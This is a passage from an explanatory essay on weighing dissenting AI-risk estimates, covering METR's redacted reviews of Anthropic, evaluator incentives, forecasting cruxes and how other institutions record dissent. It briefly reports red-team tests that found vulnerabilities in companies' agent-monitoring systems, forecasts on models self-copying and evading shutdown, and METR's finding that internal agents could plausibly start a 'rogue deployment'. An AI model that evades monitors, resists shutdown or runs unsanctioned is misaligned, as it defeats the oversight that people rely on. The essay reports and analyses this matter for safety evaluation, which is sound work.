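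In some of METR's other work, redactions have mattered less. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was missing from its public evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including details of a checklist and longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it had affected the conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the evaluators said that no redacted information was important to their conclusions except where they noted it. A statement like this is more useful to readers of a heavily redacted report than a count of the missing pages.

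A company can also leave evidence out of its report from the start, in which case there are no redaction marks to show readers that something is missing and where. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's February report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see in full. METR didn't review whether leaving that material out was appropriate.

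Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. A less drastic option would be to let a second group of evaluators read METR's full report in confidence and publish only their own estimate of the acceleration. If they wrote down their estimate before learning METR's, agreement between the two would be additional evidence, and competitors would learn very little from the published estimate.

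### Who decides what an evaluator can publish

On 15 October 2026, three weeks before the assessment came out, Anthropic announced a different arrangement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Before the announcement, researchers and evaluators had raised concerns that the leading companies could influence independent reviews by restricting publication and controlling access to information.

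| Arrangement | What Anthropic could do before publication |
| --- | --- |
| Review of October 2025 | Check the text for confidential information under a non-disclosure agreement; it made no changes |
| Assessment of November 2026 | Redact any non-public information, but not METR's main conclusions about risk |
| Employee-level access, announced October 2026 | Make limited redactions, in areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture |

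Under the new arrangement, METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's prior approval. McCandlish has said that the November assessment began well before the arrangement for embedded evaluators and is separate from it. The assessment's heavy redactions therefore don't show that Anthropic broke its new promise, or how the company will keep it.

The new terms seem to allow METR to publish much more. Commercial sensitivity, one of McCandlish's two reasons for the November redactions, isn't among the areas CNA lists. But the phrase "areas such as" leaves room for others, and a company could describe many facts about how it trains models as details of their architecture. A good test will come when METR wants to publish something that is important to a risk estimate but would also help a competitor. The usefulness of the new rights will depend largely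 on who settles that dispute and how quickly.

Deeper access also changes which mistakes an evaluator can catch. In 2025 METR had to ask Anthropic how much pressure training had put on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic found reason to doubt its first answer. An evaluator with access to the company's internal systems may be able to look for the answer directly.

METR has found other problems by testing systems itself. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its employees and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had also found new vulnerabilities in a similar exercise at OpenAI. Written answers from the companies probably wouldn't have revealed weaknesses that the companies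 hadn't found.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he too supported giving independent evaluators employee-like access. If several companies gave the same evaluator such access on similar terms, readers could compare its findings across companies. An evaluator that works closely with one company can tell whether that company is speeding up, but not whether its rivals are.

### The evaluator's own incentives

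METR doesn't accept payment from the companies whose models it evaluates. Donors fund it, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. But METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

If a company stopped providing free tokens, a well-funded evaluator could presumably buy many of the tokens itself, but it couldn't buy eleven weeks with the company's internal data. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to keep its estimate near the company's, even if nobody at the company threatens it. Forecasters in the reputational model similarly move their reports towards the consensus.

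A company's choice of evaluators can bias the published reviews even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose half of qualified evaluators are strict enough to reject a particular risk report and the other half would accept it. If the company invites evaluators at random but brings back only those who accepted its last report, the published reviews will become steadily more favourable.

METR's published record gives some evidence that it is independent. It raised specific objections in every review, told readers in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and said in November that the company's public report had understated the acceleration. However, in its first three reviews it accepted the conclusion that the risk was low. An honest evaluator would do this if the risk really was low, but so would an evaluator that was willing to criticise a company's methods and reluctant to call its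 model dangerous.

The November disagreement is also an imperfect test of an evaluator's independence. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and news that its research had doubled in speed could attract investors as well as worry them. McCandlish also agreed with much of the assessment the day it came out, and within a week Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. By then METR disagreed more with what the company had told the public in August than with what its leaders believed in November. A clearer test would be a case in which an evaluator said that a company should not release a model and the company still wanted to.

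Evaluators may instead have incentives to report alarming findings, which attract attention and may help them raise money from donors who care about AI catastrophe. People who are already worried are also more likely to take a job at such a group. In this case, though, METR's researchers don't seem to have found what they expected. They thought beforehand that a large acceleration would be surprising, and Mowshowitz, who had expected one, criticised them for being surprised. A finding that goes against an evaluator's expectations deserves somewhat more trust than one that confirms them.

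Someone other than the company's management could choose the evaluator. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's board, can request an external review of the company's risk reports, but it had not requested one for the August report by the time Anthropic published it. If the trust picked the reviewer and guaranteed a second visit whatever the reviewer concluded after the first, the reviewer would have less reason to worry about losing access. The company would still control much of what the reviewer saw, unless the guarantee also covered access to data.

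## Justifying and recording a minority judgement

Anthropic and METR were partly measuring different things, and a reader who knows that can allow for it. In most disputes about AI risk, the source of the disagreement is harder to identify. Someone who publishes a minority judgement can make this much easier for the reader by identifying where they disagree with the consensus and saying what would change their mind.

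### Where two estimates part

The usual method is to break the risk into a chain of steps and ask both sides for the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying each side's probabilities gives its overall estimate. The ratio between the two overall estimates is the product of the ratios at each step, so the logarithms of the step ratios add up to the logarithm of the overall ratio, and each one measures how much of the gap comes from that step.

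In one example, worried experts gave a median forecast of 20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while sceptics gave 0.12%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports enough of the two groups' other median forecasts to divide the gap roughly into three steps. "Powerful AI" here means AI that outperforms people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

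| Step (by 2100) | Worried group | Sceptics | Ratio | Share of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powerful AI exists | 88% | 90% | 0.98 | None |
| AI then kills over 60% of people within five years | 36% | 1.1% | 33 | 68% |
| Humanity then dies out or never recovers | 63% | 12% | 5.2 | 32% |
| All three | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 100% |

The split is rough, because dividing one median by another doesn't give a true conditional probability, and a catastrophe could take longer than five years. Still, the groups didn't disagree about whether powerful AI is coming this century. About two-thirds of the gap between them is about whether it would kill most people, and the rest is about whether the survivors could rebuild.

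The middle step needs splitting again. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to how soon AI will go far beyond human abilities, how often AI systems develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

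The choice of steps can bias the estimate. The sceptics argued that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, and the worried group argued that many things must go right for it to survive. If extinction takes ten steps, each 60% likely given the ones before, its probability is 0.6%. If survival takes ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, the probability of extinction is 65%. Building the chain both ways is worthwhile because a large gap between the answers is a reason to distrust both.

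*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the two sides' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Definitional and moral disagreements don't belong in the chain. The parties should settle definitions before they estimate anything. Moral differences affect how bad a loss would be, so they change the action threshold but not the probability.

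### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought the sceptics and worried experts together in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. The institute tried this because neither side had persuaded the other in its 2022 tournament, and some critics thought the participants had never properly engaged with the arguments.

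The project recruited 22 people. In the tournament, the 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and other specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them, and the institute found others through a wider search. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The two groups argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, each between one sceptic and one worried participant.

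The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the arguments. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other would have put them, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate well, though a few participants still felt misunderstood. Rosenberg and colleagues found differences that went beyond AI. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with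 several steps.

One commenter on *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that this last difference comes from the positions people were defending, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another accepted this but did not think it was an excuse, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their good judgement.

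Adversarial collaboration has had mixed results in other fields. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some had run studies that showed when each theory held, which nobody can do for a catastrophe in 2100.

The sceptics still worried about the danger. One thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. On that view, eight weeks of argument could hardly have changed what anyone should do.

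### Observations that would move each side

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible "cruxes", mostly events that could happen by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100, and made forecasts for the few dozen most promising. The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild. Here are a typical pair's forecasts, under the study's aliases.

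| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues gave the finding a 22% chance, which lies between the two forecasts, and calculated that the gap would shrink to 21.5 points on average. (The rounded figures in the table give 21.7.) So answering one of the best questions that 22 people could find in eight weeks would, on average, close about a twentieth of the disagreement.

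Yael doesn't expect even that. On Yael's probabilities, the average estimate after 2030 is 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%, the same as today, because it is inconsistent to expect to change your mind in a particular direction. Only someone who thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does would expect the gap to shrink on average. In general, if two people give an observation the same probability, they can't expect it to bring them closer on average.

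They should instead look for an event that one of them thinks is much more likely than the other does, and agree on what it would imply about the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example in which Alice puts the probability of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would raise it to 90% if AI transformed economic growth by 2030, and lower it to less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree because Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. By 2030 they will know whether it happened, and will almost agree on the probability of extinction.

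Arithmetic makes confident sceptics hard to move. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later raising it to 1% or higher, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. It is therefore fair to ask them for an unlikely event that would change their mind a lot, but not for a likely one. For the median sceptic, the finding about self-copying models was such an unlikely event. They gave it only a 1% chance, but it would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%.

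For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would update if superforecasters did, and the worried group would update if five named alignment researchers did. If three of those five halved their estimates, the median worried participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. A dissenter with a crux like this is deferring to their own side, and should also ask what evidence would change those people's minds.

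Several questions often raised in public debate, such as whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year or whether the government would require testing, made no difference to the median member of either group. These rankings come from 22 people who often spent only ten minutes on a forecast, so small differences between questions mean little.

### What has happened since

The question about self-copying models is still open, but the evidence has shifted towards "yes". Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five frontier models on 86 tasks involved in self-replication. They found no credible threat at the time, although the models succeeded at many of the components and were improving quickly. METR assessed the agents that four leading companies used internally in early 2026 and concluded that these agents could plausibly have been able and motivated to start a small "rogue deployment",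 in which agents operate without any human knowing. For the answer to be "yes", models must also be able to survive in the wild. But a sceptic who gave "yes" a 1% chance in 2023 should probably give it a higher chance now.

The participants also forecast whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median worried participant 10%. The proofs of 2026 seem to show clearly that it has, but both groups had said in advance that this would hardly change their estimates of catastrophe. The worried group's median estimate would even be slightly lower if AI succeeded than if it failed. Because both groups recorded this in 2023, neither can easily claim now that the proofs support its view.

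Superforecasters have moved closer to experts on how much AI will matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 panellists repeated an earlier forecast of AI's impact by 2040, using a ten-point scale on which electricity scores 8. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, roughly halving the gap. The scale counts good effects as well as bad ones, so this convergence doesn't show that the groups now agree about catastrophe.

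Another set of opponents has tried to find its cruxes. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, and its team thinks superintelligence is likely within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and found none. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, they agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that independent auditors should regularly examine frontier models.

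Agreement between opponents is usually good evidence, but opponents can share an error. Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Ten months after the statement appeared, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, though it is debatable whether they did so independently.

### Judgements that serve their author

Outsiders have reason to discount a developer's finding that its own model is safe, because that finding lets the developer sell it. They can also discount a developer's warning, because it makes the product seem powerful to investors and customers and may lead to rules that burden smaller rivals. David Sacks made the argument about rules in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering", and again when he called Amodei's November 2026 plan "regulatory capture".

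How much these interests matter depends on how they change what the speaker would say. Suppose a reader thinks a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous and then hears a one-word verdict.

| Speaker | Calls a safe model dangerous | Calls a dangerous model dangerous | Reader's estimate after "safe" | Reader's estimate after "dangerous" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has no stake | 10% | 80% | 5% | 67% |
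| Gains from reassurance | 2% | 30% | 15% | 79% |
| Gains from alarm | 40% | 95% | 2% | 37% |
| Has one of these two interests, but the reader can't tell which | 21% | 63% | 11% | 43% |

A verdict is stronger evidence than a neutral party's if it goes against the speaker's interest, and much weaker if it serves that interest. The last row shows that when a speaker has opposing interests and the reader can't tell which is stronger, either verdict is weaker evidence than a neutral party's. This counts against a common defence of AI companies, that their opposing interests cancel out.

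A self-serving departure from consensus should therefore need more support when it comes without evidence that others can check. A test that anyone can repeat counts the same whoever ran it first. The author may still have chosen which tests to run and which to publish, so readers should ask for the full list of tests and an outside replication. These address selective reporting better than a stricter standard for each result.

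A company whose warning is dismissed as marketing can respond by doing something that would be foolish if the warning were insincere, such as accepting rules that burden it more than its rivals. It can also point to people who held the same view before they had anything to sell. Neither response proves that the warning is right, but both make it less likely that the warning is just marketing. Sacks's charge also doesn't show that the proposed rules are bad, because a rule that suits a large company can still do everyone else more good than harm.

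People can have a stake in a risk estimate besides money. A reader who commented on the adversarial collaboration observed that if AI safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster who raised their estimate from 0.1% to 2% would lose little. But superforecasters have a reputation for calm to protect, so the asymmetry is smaller than that reader suggests. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. An author who can't be independent can at least write down, before seeing a result, how they would respond if it were the opposite of what they expect.

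### How other institutions record dissent

US intelligence agencies print dissents next to the majority view in their joint estimates. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, most agencies judged that Saddam Hussein's government was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, disagreed in the same document. It accepted that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons but saw no compelling evidence of a comprehensive programme, and it declined to predict when Iraq would finish work that INR did not see happening.

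Much of the dispute was about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. INR relied on specialists at the Department of Energy, who thought the tubes were poorly suited to enriching uranium. The Energy Department rejected the argument about the tubes but accepted the majority's conclusion on other grounds. METR later also rejected an argument of Anthropic's while accepting its conclusion.

After the invasion, inspectors concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. INR's written reasons for dissenting had held up, but they had little influence. The public version of the estimate left out INR's dissent and mentioned only that some specialists doubted the tubes were for nuclear use, and few members of Congress read the classified text. INR had also accepted the majority's mistaken view that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so its success on the nuclear question doesn't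 show that its dissents are reliable in general.

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee can challenge an established agency position by filing a "differing professional opinion". They must describe the agency's position, explain their own, and say what could happen if the agency doesn't change its position. A small panel of colleagues who took no part in the original decision reviews the case, and the dissenter can propose candidates for one of the seats. A senior manager then decides, and the dissenter can appeal.

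Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its operator showed that it met the required safety standards for earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his opinion and then his appeal, and the plant kept running. But Peck got a written answer, and outsiders can read both sides. The procedure's weakness is that the agency judges a complaint against itself. AI companies could still learn from it. When senior people at Anthropic disagreed about a risk rating in August 2026, the public learned of it only from a Claude model's review.

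Studies of earthquake risk at nuclear plants include expert disagreement in their estimates. In the 1980s, two large studies of plants in the eastern United States gave very different results, partly because they treated experts with outlying views differently. A committee under Robert Budnitz responded in 1997 with rules for using expert judgement. A panel must represent the centre, body and range of the views that informed specialists would hold or, in later guidance, of technically defensible interpretations. Panel members can argue for a model they favour at one stage, but must then weigh all the models impartially, while separate reviewers watch the process.

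The panel therefore includes and weights a defensible model even if it has few supporters, and that model can dominate the result. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of a damaging earthquake at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. With equal weights, the average is about 1 in 4,800, and 96% of that comes from the fifth expert. The panel's most important decision is then which models count as defensible. After a large Swiss study that followed these rules produced high estimates, Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked for one of the nuclear plants, argued in print that the method exaggerated the danger. Klügel's employer had an interest in that conclusion, but other specialists could check the argument.

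Climate scientists have debated whether seeking consensus hides the worst possibilities. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but this range left out any rapid acceleration in the flow of ice sheets, which scientists couldn't yet estimate. That year, Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that the emphasis on consensus had given readers too little sense of the more extreme outcomes. Defenders of consensus reply that governments find it harder to dismiss a statement that everyone has accepted. As a compromise, the panel's 2021 report kept a main range and added that scientists couldn't rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high.

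The *International AI Safety Report*, which about a hundred experts produce for governments under Yoshua Bengio, records disagreement in words. According to its January 2025 edition, some experts consider a loss of control over AI implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because of its severity. Governments can learn from this that all three views have serious supporters, but not how many experts hold each view, what probabilities they would give or what evidence would change their minds. A minister therefore couldn't compare any of the views with a threshold for action.

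### A model statement

The statement below, by an imaginary evaluator in December 2026, is invented except for the panel's forecasts. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by the end of 2050 and, if one happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying these gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. The evaluator averages this with its own estimate in log odds. The last row follows a recommendation by Sarma and colleagues to tie reassessment to concrete, observable triggers.

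| Item | Statement |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Will an AI-driven event kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2031? |
| Own-evidence estimate | 45% |
| All-things-considered estimate | 24%. The evaluator's own estimate gets a third of the weight, because its tests are new but its staff read the same research as the panel. |
| Consensus and source | About 16%, calculated from two medians of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel (May–June 2026). Nobody has asked the panel this exact question. |
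| Main reason for the gap | Both sides expect people to use AI agents widely in running or attacking critical infrastructure (evaluator 90%, panel members consulted 80%). If so, the evaluator gives a 50% chance of an event this large, and the panel members 20%. This second step accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the gap. |
| Withheld evidence | Details of how three companies' agents failed on simulated power grids, which attackers could use. Two outside engineers have read them. Without this evidence, the evaluator's two estimates would be 30% and 20%, so a reader who gives it no weight should see the recommendation as break-even. |
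| Interests | The evaluator sells safety tests to grid operators and would gain from the rule it recommends. The three companies gave it free access to their agents. |
| Recommended action and threshold | Until 2032, require a person to approve every change that an AI agent makes to grid controls. This would cost $2 billion and prevent a tenth of the expected loss. If an event would cost $100 billion on average, the rule is worthwhile above 2 / (0.1 × 100) = 20%. |
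| What would change the evaluator's mind | Another team will repeat the tests by June 2027. If the agents pass, which the evaluator thinks is 40% likely, its own-evidence estimate will fall to 25% and its all-things-considered estimate to 19%, and it will withdraw the recommendation. If they fail, its own-evidence estimate will rise to 58%. It will also withdraw the recommendation if the panel answers this exact question with a median below 12%. |
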